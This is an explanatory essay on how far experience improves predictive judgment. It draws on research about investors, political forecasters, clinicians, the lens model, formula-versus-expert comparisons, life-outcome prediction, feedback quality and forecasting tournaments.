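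With thousands of funds, some will have superb records by luck. In 2010, Eugene Fama and Kenneth French tried to estimate how many. They took the monthly returns of US stock funds from 1984 to 2006 and removed each fund's average advantage or disadvantage to create a set of imaginary funds with no skill. They then drew months at random, thousands of times, to see how good the luckiest records would look. After fees, few real funds showed enough skill to cover their costs. Before fees, the real funds included more extreme winners and losers than luck would produce, so a few managers apparently did have skill.

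Day traders, who buy and sell within the same day, get far more practice than fund managers and learn the result within hours. Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti followed everyone who took up day trading in Brazil's stock futures market between 2013 and 2015. Of those who continued for more than 300 days, 97 percent lost money. This is slightly weaker evidence against learning than it seems, because someone who loses a little on an average day is more likely to be behind after 300 days than after 30, even if the losses are getting smaller. On the other hand, dropout should have made the remaining traders look better.

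The best evidence of skill also comes from day traders. Brad Barber and colleagues used records from 1992 to 2006 to rank day traders in Taiwan by their returns in one year and check how they did in the next. The top 500 went on to earn about 0.38 percent a day after costs. If they had only been lucky, their returns would have fallen back to the average, so they had an advantage the others lacked. But fewer than 1 percent of day traders could reliably make money after costs, and we cannot tell from the ranking whether those few had learned their skill by trading, already had it when they started, or had better information.

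Some investors have skill, but most do not seem to gain it from years of trading. Kahneman and Klein would expect this, because any public information that predicted a stock's performance would already be in its price.

### Political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades testing people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. By 2003 he had collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 of them, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. For a typical question, the expert gave a probability to each of three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth staying about the same, going up or going down. Tetlock asked experts about their own specialties and about other parts of the world, so he could compare specialists with educated outsiders on the same questions.

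The experts were about as accurate overall as someone who always gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Specialists did no better than the outsiders, whom Tetlock compared to attentive newspaper readers. Having a doctorate, access to classified information or many years of experience made almost no difference. Undergraduates given only a short briefing on each country did worse than the experts, so knowing something about politics did help. But accuracy stopped improving at roughly the knowledge of an attentive newspaper reader, an even earlier plateau than in clinical judgment.

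Kahneman and Klein attribute the failure to the environment and conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They ask readers to imagine the twentieth century if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody could have predicted the sex of those eggs, and much of the century depended on it.

The example is persuasive about the largest events, but Tetlock's data count against the general claim. Statistical formulas that did little more than extend recent trends beat the experts by a clear margin, so at least part of the experts' error was avoidable.

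Critics of the study can point to two features that made any benefit of experience hard to detect. Many of the questions looked several years ahead, where even a well-informed person has little to go on. The experts also had no training in stating probabilities. Someone who understands a country well but says "90 percent" when 70 would be right will score badly, and a short course might have fixed that without teaching them anything about politics. When Tetlock later ran the Good Judgment Project, with shorter-range questions and some training in probability, he found forecasters who did much better. His 2005 results are strong evidence that an ordinary career as a political expert does not improve long-range forecasts, but weak evidence about what deliberate training could do.

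### Confidence that outgrows accuracy

Tetlock's experts were also far too confident. Events they called impossible or nearly so happened about 15 percent of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. Experts who explained most events by a single big idea did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty.

In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After the field tests and an interview, he felt he knew each candidate and could tell how they would do. Kahneman and Klein recount that the officer school regularly sent back statistics showing that these assessments had almost no value. He still felt just as certain about the next candidate, and he called this the illusion of validity.

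In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, people's confidence rose much more than their accuracy as they learned more about a patient. Oskamp gave 32 people, including practicing clinical psychologists and psychology students, a real patient's life story in four installments. After each installment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the patient's behavior and attitudes and estimated how likely they were to be right. Between the first installment and the last, their accuracy rose from 26 to 28 percent, while their confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent. Random guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. The experiment tested the effect of more information about one patient rather than more years of practice, though clinicians also take in a lot of case information over a long career.

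In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth proposed a way that experience itself could do this. Suppose 70 percent of job applicants would turn out well, and a manager picks among them no better than at random. About seven in ten hires will still succeed, so after a hundred hires the manager can look back on about seventy successes. As in the earlier hiring example, the manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, such successes raise the manager's confidence, and managers with longer careers have more of them.

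Therapists' views of their own progress fit the model. Goldberg and colleagues cite a multinational study of more than 4,000 therapists, most of whom felt they were developing professionally throughout their careers. Those with 15 or more years in practice were more likely than less experienced therapists to feel their work was effective. Goldberg and colleagues measured the results of a different group of therapists, so some of those surveyed may really have improved. But the paper also cites research showing that therapists tend to overrate their own effectiveness and miss cases that are going badly.

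More confident clinicians tend to be slightly more accurate. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because small studies with weak or negative results seem to have been more likely to be published, the reverse of the usual publication bias.

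Miller and colleagues take this to mean that clinicians' confidence is better calibrated than researchers had assumed, but a correlation cannot establish calibration. Rain was more frequent when Brier's forecasters gave it a higher chance, yet their high forecasts were still far too confident. A correlation of 0.15 is also little help in choosing which clinician to believe. If two clinicians disagreed, the more confident one would be more accurate only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the more experienced one.

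## Estimating how predictable the outcome is

Simple formulas beat Tetlock's political experts, so the experts could have done better. Without such a comparison, a poor record could mean that nobody can learn the domain or that nobody has learned it yet. To tell which, we need to estimate the best accuracy that the available information allows.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik provided a framework for such estimates in the 1950s. His "lens model" treats a judgment and the outcome it concerns as two separate results of the same cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, in which doctors looked at biopsy slides and estimated how long the patients would live. The cues are features of the slides, and the outcome is the number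 of months each patient survived.

A researcher first finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts survival, then a second weighted sum that best reproduces the doctor's estimates. In 1964 Ledyard Tucker published an equation that uses these two formulas to break the doctor's accuracy into parts:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
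- Re is predictability, the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that best predicts them.
- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the formula that best reproduces them. It falls if the doctor gives different estimates for identical slides.
- G is knowledge, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It equals 1 if the doctor gives the cues the right relative weights.
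- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero if the doctor makes good use of something the formulas omit, such as an unrecorded cue or a telling combination of cues.

Suppose Re is 0.70, Rs is 0.80, G is 0.75 and C is 0. The doctor's accuracy is then 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.42. Perfect consistency (Rs = 1) would raise it to 0.525, and adding perfect knowledge (G = 1) would raise it to 0.70, the maximum. If Re were 0.05 instead, no training could raise the doctor's accuracy above 0.05 in this model, even with perfect knowledge and consistency.

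Re gives only a lower bound on how predictable an outcome is, because it depends on which cues the researcher recorded and on the kind of formula used to combine them. A new cue or a better kind of model might raise it, so an outcome with a low Re may still be predictable. For example, suppose a light comes on exactly when two switches are in the same position. Anyone who knows the rule and sees the switches can predict the light perfectly. But if people flip the switches at random, no weighted sum of the two positions predicts the light at all, so Re is zero.

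*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled lens model results for 259 judgment tasks. The averages were 0.55 for accuracy, 0.81 for how well judges weighted the cues (G), 0.80 for how consistently they applied those weights (Rs), 0.79 for how predictable the outcome was from the cues (Re), and 0.05 for the agreement between judgments and outcomes that the linear models missed (C). Judges weighted the cues about as well in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones, which suggests that their lower accuracy in unpredictable tasks came mostly from the tasks themselves. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues and no more accurate. The published version (2008) used a slightly different set of 249 tasks and reached the same main conclusions.

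The average Re of 0.79 is weak evidence of how predictable outcomes are outside the laboratory, because about four in five of the tasks were laboratory experiments, where the researchers could choose how predictable to make the outcome.

### What formulas reveal about unused predictability

If a formula predicts better than a professional who has the same information, the professional has left some of that information unused. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) traces this line of research to Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed 20 studies. Meehl counted only one in the clinicians' favor, and he should have scored that one as a tie.

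In *Man versus Model of Man*, Lewis Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula that imitated a person's judgments could be more accurate than that person. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, using the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scales that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He used the patients' actual diagnoses only to test these formulas, not to build them.

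Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, and 28 were at least as accurate when rounded to two decimal places. Even when Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 72 percent of the comparisons. The formulas did better because they used each psychologist's weights without the variation caused by boredom, fatigue and distraction.

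| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average formula imitating a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Three scales added together, minus two others | 0.44 |
| Best weighted sum of all 11 scales | 0.46 |

For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. Perfect consistency would have raised accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.31, while using the correct weights as well would have raised it to 0.46. The psychologists therefore had a good deal left to learn, mainly about how the scales related to the diagnosis. But even the best weighted sum accounted for only 21 percent of the variance in the diagnoses.

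Goldberg's data also show why a formula needs testing on new cases. In his smallest sample, of 42 patients, the best weighted sum of the 11 scales had a correlation of 0.66 with the diagnosis, but with so few patients, a formula fitted to pure noise would typically reach about 0.5. Only accuracy on cases not used to build the formula gives a trustworthy lower bound on how predictable the outcome is. Errors in the recorded outcomes can make the outcome look less predictable than it is. If some of the hospitals' diagnoses were wrong, the scales may have predicted patients' true conditions better than the correlation of 0.46 suggests.

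A formula can predict better than professionals even when its weights aren't optimal. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Robyn Dawes presented evidence that formulas with equal or intuitively chosen weights also outperform clinical intuition.

Across many fields, formulas are on average modestly more accurate than human judges. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, though clinicians did as well or better in some studies. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found a 13 percent advantage in their most rigorous set of studies, about the same as the gain from experience that Spengler and colleagues reported. Kaufmann and Wittmann examined formulas that imitate their judges and found no clear sign that the formulas' advantage depends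 on the field or on whether the judges are experts.

### What people know that formulas omit

Critics of these comparisons object that people do some of the hardest work before a formula makes any prediction, because they choose the cues and often score them too. Goldberg partly agreed, and wanted clinicians to look for new cues and leave combining them to formulas. Among Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to work out the cues themselves reached an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who were given the values. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that part of people's skill is noticing cues, which tests on prepared profiles don't measure.

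Meehl himself raised the problem of rare but decisive facts. A formula might give a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include. The objection is sound, but overriding a formula helps only if people can tell a decisive fact from an irrelevant detail. The clinicians who revised their predictions about fractures after the operation did not reliably improve them.

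In intensive care, doctors were better than scoring systems at telling which patients would die. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) combined 12 studies that compared the two during a patient's first 24 hours in the unit. The doctors' diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a death prediction among patients who died with the odds among survivors, was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems. Doctors can see things at the bedside that the scores leave out. Some of their advantage may also come from self-fulfilling predictions, since a doctor who expects a patient to die may withdraw treatment.

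If the doctors' advantage is real, their accuracy is a better lower bound on predictability than the formula's. An estimate of predictability should start from the best accuracy any person or formula has achieved.

### Chaos and competition

Understanding what makes an outcome hard to predict gives a stronger reason to expect a limit on accuracy than repeated failures to predict it. However many people and formulas fail, someone may still find a better method.

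Weather follows known physical laws, but it is chaotic, so tiny differences in its present state grow into large ones. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer weather simulation from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. Within a couple of simulated months, the new run bore no resemblance to the original.

Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements would then extend the useful forecast by only two days. Extending it by ten days would take measurements 32 times as accurate. Lorenz later argued that the real limit is stricter, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. A forecaster can therefore become very good at predicting tomorrow's rain, but can do little better than the seasonal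 average when predicting a particular day two months away.

In financial markets, competition removes predictability. If public information showed that a share selling for $100 would be worth $110 next week, traders would buy it until the price was close to $110. After that, the price would move mainly in response to unexpected news, because it would already reflect the news people expected. Eugene Fama set out this argument, known as the efficient-market hypothesis, in a 1970 review.

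Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that markets cannot be perfectly efficient. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn anything by researching companies, so people would stop doing it. Prices therefore have to remain predictable enough for investors to recover the cost of their research.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) examined 97 published variables that had predicted differences in stock returns. Investors who used them would have earned 26 percent less after the original data ended, and 58 percent less once the research was published. Luck in the original data could explain the first drop, but the larger drop after publication suggests that traders acted on the research.

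The limit from competition depends on what other traders know, unlike the limit from chaos. A trader with a better model can predict prices until rivals catch up, so training may help for a while even in an efficient market. For the same reason, a formula that fits past prices may predict less accurately once people trade on it.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Many things that shape a person's life never get into any dataset. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of how much this limits prediction, a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge that drew entries from 160 teams. It used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age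 nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, eviction and a parent's job loss. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organizers scored the predictions against outcomes they had withheld for other families.

The score was R², the proportion by which predictions reduce squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45, close to that of the best weighted sum in Goldberg's study. The best entries were only slightly better than a formula that used four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

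The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, interprets the shared errors as evidence that some people are intrinsically hard to predict, whatever the algorithm. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) rejects any fixed division between reducible and irreducible error, because better research keeps removing error that had seemed irreducible. The second view fits the evidence better. Every team had the same data, so the shared errors show that changing the method made little difference, but they don't show whether other data would have improved the predictions.

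Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). One boy, whom they call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother later put a stop to it, and his grades recovered. A survey at age nine could not have recorded these events because they had not happened yet.

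A girl called Lola scored 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbor got her ready for school every morning. The survey could have recorded such help but did not. Another girl, Hennessey, had reported in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of the four possible answers, so the data could not distinguish their violent conflicts from a merely distant relationship.

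Lundberg and colleagues found that different things had mattered in different families. They did not find a few missing questions that would have made the predictions much better. A model would need a great many families to learn about everything that mattered, but the teams had outcomes for only 2,121, or one family for every six variables. The Challenge therefore leaves open how much of the error came from missing information and how much from too few cases.

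Later research on the same families found similarly low predictability for most outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The highest R² was 0.63, for whether the child's parents were married to each other. The more complex procedure typically raised R² by only 0.01 over a formula that used a single variable. The researchers had data on no more families than the teams in the Challenge did, so the results do not show whether more cases would help.

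Outcomes that combined several survey questions were easier to predict than the rest, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Random errors in individual answers partly cancel out when researchers combine them, so some of the apparent unpredictability of people's lives may come from noise in the surveys.

A different kind of data may also raise the limit. In *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025), researchers used language models to analyze essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The essays predicted the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. Researchers already had the essays but needed a new method to extract this information.

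### Putting a number on irreducible error

Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error as the variance in outcomes among people who are identical on every recorded variable. We can therefore estimate it directly by finding pairs of cases that match on all those variables and counting how often their outcomes differ. For a yes-or-no outcome, half the proportion of pairs that differ estimates the irreducible part of the Brier score. If 30 out of 100 matched pairs of patients had different outcomes, the irreducible error would be about 0.15.

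The method works because two cases that each have probability p of the event will have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the average Brier score of a forecaster who always says p. For the events in the first section that happen 80 percent of the time, 32 percent of pairs would differ, and half of 0.32 is 0.16, the same score as before.

Good matches become harder to find as the number of variables grows. Among 4,242 families with 12,942 variables each, probably no two match on everything. Pairs that match only roughly will have different outcomes more often, which makes the estimate of irreducible error too high.

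When close matches are unavailable, the best accuracy achieved on new cases still gives an upper limit on irreducible error. If a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on a large set of new patients, the irreducible error for anyone with the same information can't be much above 0.12. A doctor who scores 0.20 on those patients could therefore improve by about 0.08 or more. A model's failure to predict well is less informative. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect irreducible error to keep AI from forecasting political events much better than trained people. No number of poor models could prove this, because a sufficiently accurate one could still disprove it.

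A learning curve gives a rougher estimate. If we assume that the learnable part of the error shrinks as 1/√n, we can calculate where the curve will level off from two points on it. In the first section's table, the errors after 100 and 10,000 cases imply that it levels off at 0.15, but that figure includes the error from bad feedback.

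## Checking what feedback the learner receives

To find out how much of a learner's error comes from bad feedback, we have to look at where the feedback comes from and which cases it covers. We can do this using the six relations that Hogarth and colleagues describe between the learning setting and the target setting. They illustrate each relation with the earlier example of a personnel manager who chooses recruits by their scores on a hiring test.

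### Six relations between the two settings

The relations and examples in this table come from Hogarth and colleagues. The questions are a practical way to tell the relations apart.

| Relation | The manager's situation | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The test predicts performance perfectly | Does the same score always go with the same performance? |
| Match with noise | The test predicts performance imperfectly, and the errors are random | Are the errors spread evenly, or do they cluster in one kind of candidate? |
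| Filtered data | The company hired only high scorers, so nobody knows how low scorers would have done | Which cases have no recorded outcome, and why? |
| Changed population | The local university has lowered its admission standards, and strong candidates no longer apply | Do today's cases come from the same source as the old ones? |
| Treatment that alters the outcome | Recruits get excellent mentors, who improve their performance | Did anyone act on the judgment in a way that affected the result? |
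| No relation | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with performance | Do people who rate high on this cue do better than people who rate low? |

Hogarth and colleagues classify an exact match and a match with noise as kind and the other four relations as wicked, though they add that some environments are kinder than others.

Filtered data can make a good test look poor. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all candidates, and the company hires the top fifth of scorers. If both scores and performance follow bell curves, the correlation among the people hired will be only about 0.26, because their scores are so similar. The manager might therefore drop a useful test, and hiring more high scorers would not reveal the mistake.

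Learners sometimes filter their own feedback. Suppose half the graduates of a certain college would do well in the job. A manager who hires two of them has a one in four chance of seeing both fail. If the manager then stops hiring from that college, no later graduate can correct the bad impression. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001. A mistaken good impression is easier to correct, because the manager keeps hiring and sees the failures.

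When the population of candidates changes, part of what the manager learned may still hold. If scores relate to performance as before, the manager can still predict how a candidate with a given score will do, but would be wrong to expect this year's best candidates to be as good as last year's. Change also does no harm when it follows a pattern the learner can learn, as people do with the seasons.

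"No relation" doesn't fit well among the wicked environments, because a manager who saw accurate reviews of recruits of every appearance could discover that looks don't matter. The false belief that they do lasts only if the manager never checks, or if something else hides the answer, such as a habit of giving good-looking recruits easier assignments.

### Why more cases don't correct a systematic mismatch

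Suppose half of all candidates would succeed in the job on their own. The company gives every recruit a mentor, and 80 percent succeed. The manager doesn't realize how much the mentors contribute, and has to predict how recruits will do at a new branch without mentors.

| Past hires | Manager's estimate centers on | Standard error | Brier score at the new branch | Brier score if past hires had no mentors |
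|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.13 | 0.356 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.342 | 0.253 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.004 | 0.340 | 0.250 |

The standard error is how far the estimate typically differs from 80 percent by chance. The manager has good reason to be unsure after 10 hires, but after 10,000 can be almost certain that the figure is between 79 and 81 percent, which is about 30 points too high for the new branch.

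In the error breakdown from the first section, the irreducible error at the branch is 0.25, because each recruit's success is a coin toss. Bad feedback adds 0.3² = 0.09, and the learnable part, the only one that shrinks with experience, is 0.16/n. Someone who had never hired anyone and said "50 percent" would have an error of 0.25, lower than that of the manager with 10,000 hires. The manager would also learn more from ten hires without mentors than from 10,000 with them.

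As the manager sees more recruits, luck averages out because it raises some results and lowers others, but the effect of mentoring remains because it pushes results in one direction.

The 80 percent estimate is the right forecast for the next recruit who will have a mentor. It misleads a manager who wants to know how good the candidates are, or who takes the high success rate as proof of skill at choosing recruits. The company could find out how much mentoring affects success by leaving a few randomly chosen recruits without mentors and comparing the two groups.

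### Delayed and ambiguous outcomes

Even accurate feedback on the right cases may come too late or be too vague to learn from. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay in the business publication Commoncog, reproduces a checklist from Hogarth's 2001 book that covers both problems. Hogarth tells readers to ask how soon they received feedback, whether it was unambiguous, whether they really know their track record, and how much luck was involved.

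His example of a wicked environment is the hospital emergency room. Patients with minor problems go back to their own doctors and those with serious ones move to another ward, so emergency physicians rarely learn how a case turned out. They still seem to learn something early on, since those with more than a year and a half of experience made fewer errors in the study described earlier. A hospital could improve the feedback by telling physicians how their cases turned out and giving them time to review the results.

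Delayed feedback reduces the number of cases a person can learn from. A manager who hires 20 people a year and needs five years to see how each turns out will have made 100 hiring decisions before the first result arrives. By then the manager may have forgotten what they expected, so Commoncog recommends writing down each judgment when making it.

Learners can also use early results in place of late ones, but only if the two are related. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts. That suggests a short-range record is some guide to longer-range accuracy. In another tournament, questions that resolve in 2030 will help to show how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over five to eight,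 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Hogarth gives "relative success in a job" as an example of ambiguous feedback. If the manager who chose the recruits also writes their performance reviews, a high score on the hiring test may lead to a generous review. The test will then appear to predict performance when it is partly predicting the manager's opinion. Having someone who hasn't seen the scores write the reviews would remove this problem.

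### Bail decisions and the defendants nobody released

Judges who set bail see outcomes only for the defendants they release. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If a released defendant misses a court date, the court records it, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come back.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City court records to predict which defendants would miss court if released, then tested it on other cases. Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court. This suggests the judges still had a good deal to learn.

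But the researchers had to account for the defendants whom judges had jailed to test whether the algorithm would make better decisions than the judges. A judge may notice things that aren't in the file, such as whether any family came to the hearing. Jailed defendants might therefore have been riskier than released ones with the same record. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions of the system it would replace.

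Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 and 14 miss court. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and choose ten of them to jail. If seven of those ten missed court, the algorithm's release list has 80 people, the same number the strict judge released, but 11 no-shows instead of 14.

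This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done, but it assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at noticing what the file omits. It also can't show what would happen if the city released defendants whom even lenient judges had jailed.

To estimate the effect for the whole city, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. They then checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing missed dates. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges because they depend partly on unobserved outcomes.

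The comparison also suggests how to correct for filtered feedback. A strict judge can learn from what happened to people whom a more lenient colleague released, and the personnel manager could look at how people with lower scores perform at another branch that hires them. If everyone uses the same cutoff, someone has to make exceptions, preferably at random, to find out how the people it excludes would have done.

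### The Good Judgment Project

Organizers of forecasting tournaments can design better feedback from the start. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five university-based teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project team, which made the most accurate forecasts in each of the first two years.

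Tetlock's 2005 study included many questions about the distant future. The new questions had deadlines and stayed open for 102 days on average. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's leader before January 1, 2012. Forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed, and they could see their own Brier scores. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over the first two years.

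The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The researchers randomly assigned some people to about 45 minutes of training at the start of the year, which taught them to check how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. They also assigned some people to work alone and others to teams that shared information and criticized each other's reasoning. At the end of the first year, they put the top 2 percent, the superforecasters, into elite teams.

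The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions open at least a month. The researchers used Brier's original scale, so the scores here are half the published ones.

| Forecasters | Forecasts made in a question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, with training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In teams, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
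| In teams, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Teams did better than people working alone at every stage. Training helped people who worked alone, but it helped people in teams less consistently. Everyone's scores improved as the deadline approached, mostly because there was more news and less time for surprises.

The project chose the superforecasters for their accuracy, so their lead does not measure what training can do for an ordinary person. They also made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. But at least part of their accuracy was skill, because they did not fall back toward the average in their second year, as they would have if they had only been lucky.

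Training produced modest gains in all four years of the tournament. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 12 percent better than those of untrained ones, though the training never took more than an hour. Taking part in an earlier year brought no significant improvement. In the second year, untrained veterans had the same average score as untrained newcomers, and in the third year they did slightly worse.

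This result is disappointing for practice with good feedback, but a year in the tournament is not much practice. The average participant answered 48 questions in the first year, while a weather forecaster makes that many daily forecasts in less than two months. Chang and colleagues also found that people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, which they interpret as a benefit of focused practice. However, people who update often may be more accurate simply because they are using more recent news.

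The feedback was also noisy. One question asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent and lowered their estimates as months passed without one. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained individuals, presumably because they had given the event a lower probability. A forecaster who learned from this question alone would have drawn the wrong lesson.

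Other researchers dispute whether training and teamwork improved judgment. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the first two years. Participants could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked better by picking easy questions or waiting for more news. When the researchers controlled for such strategies, the benefits of training and teams shrank, disappeared, or in some cases reversed.

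In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts well are skills that accurate forecasters need. She proposes a joint tournament in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. This would be the right test of whether training makes people more accurate with the same information. The original analysis compared scores within each question and checked that the gains remained after accounting for when people first forecast and how often they updated, but it could not fully separate better judgment from better timing.

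Neither analysis isolates the effect of feedback, because the untrained forecasters received scores too. Mellers and colleagues point out that forecasters in the project were generally well calibrated, like weather forecasters and bridge players, who also get clear feedback, but this compares different groups of people. The experiments provide more evidence about training and teamwork than about the effect of scoring forecasts.

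### Simulated experience

If people rarely see clear outcomes in real life, a computer can sometimes generate them. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, tested this on seven well-known probability problems. Participants with different levels of statistical training answered with and without a simulator that showed one outcome at a time. In a second experiment, participants used simulated outcomes to interpret a statistical analysis for an investment decision. Even people with little knowledge of statistics gave accurate answers after using the simulator.

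The birthday problem shows why this helps. In a group of 25 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 57 percent, much higher than most people guess. Someone using a simulator would see random groups one at a time. After 100 groups, they would have seen about 57 with a match, so they could estimate the chance without working out the formula.

A simulator corrects people's intuitions about a process that its programmer already understands. It can't show how recruits will do without mentors. If the personnel manager built one from the company's records, 80 percent of the simulated recruits would succeed, and the manager would become even more confident in the wrong answer.

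### Are difficult domains necessarily wicked?

A Commoncog essay objects to calling any domain "wicked" just because it is messy or hard to reduce to rules. It distinguishes wicked domains from ill-structured ones, in which cases with the same name vary greatly. For example, competitive advantage looks different in every business, whereas the same method solves every quadratic equation. The author had thought, partly because of Kahneman and Klein, that a domain's kindness was fixed, but he changed his mind after reading Hogarth's book.

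Hogarth was describing the conditions in which a person learns, which can differ within one domain. An emergency physician and a physician who follows patients for years may see the same disease, but only the second finds out whether the diagnosis was right. Someone can also learn an ill-structured subject from good feedback. Commoncog draws on cognitive flexibility theory, which grew out of research on medical training. According to the theory, experts in such subjects reason by comparing a new case with parts of many earlier ones. If so, a learner would do better to study varied cases with known outcomes than to memorize a few general principles.

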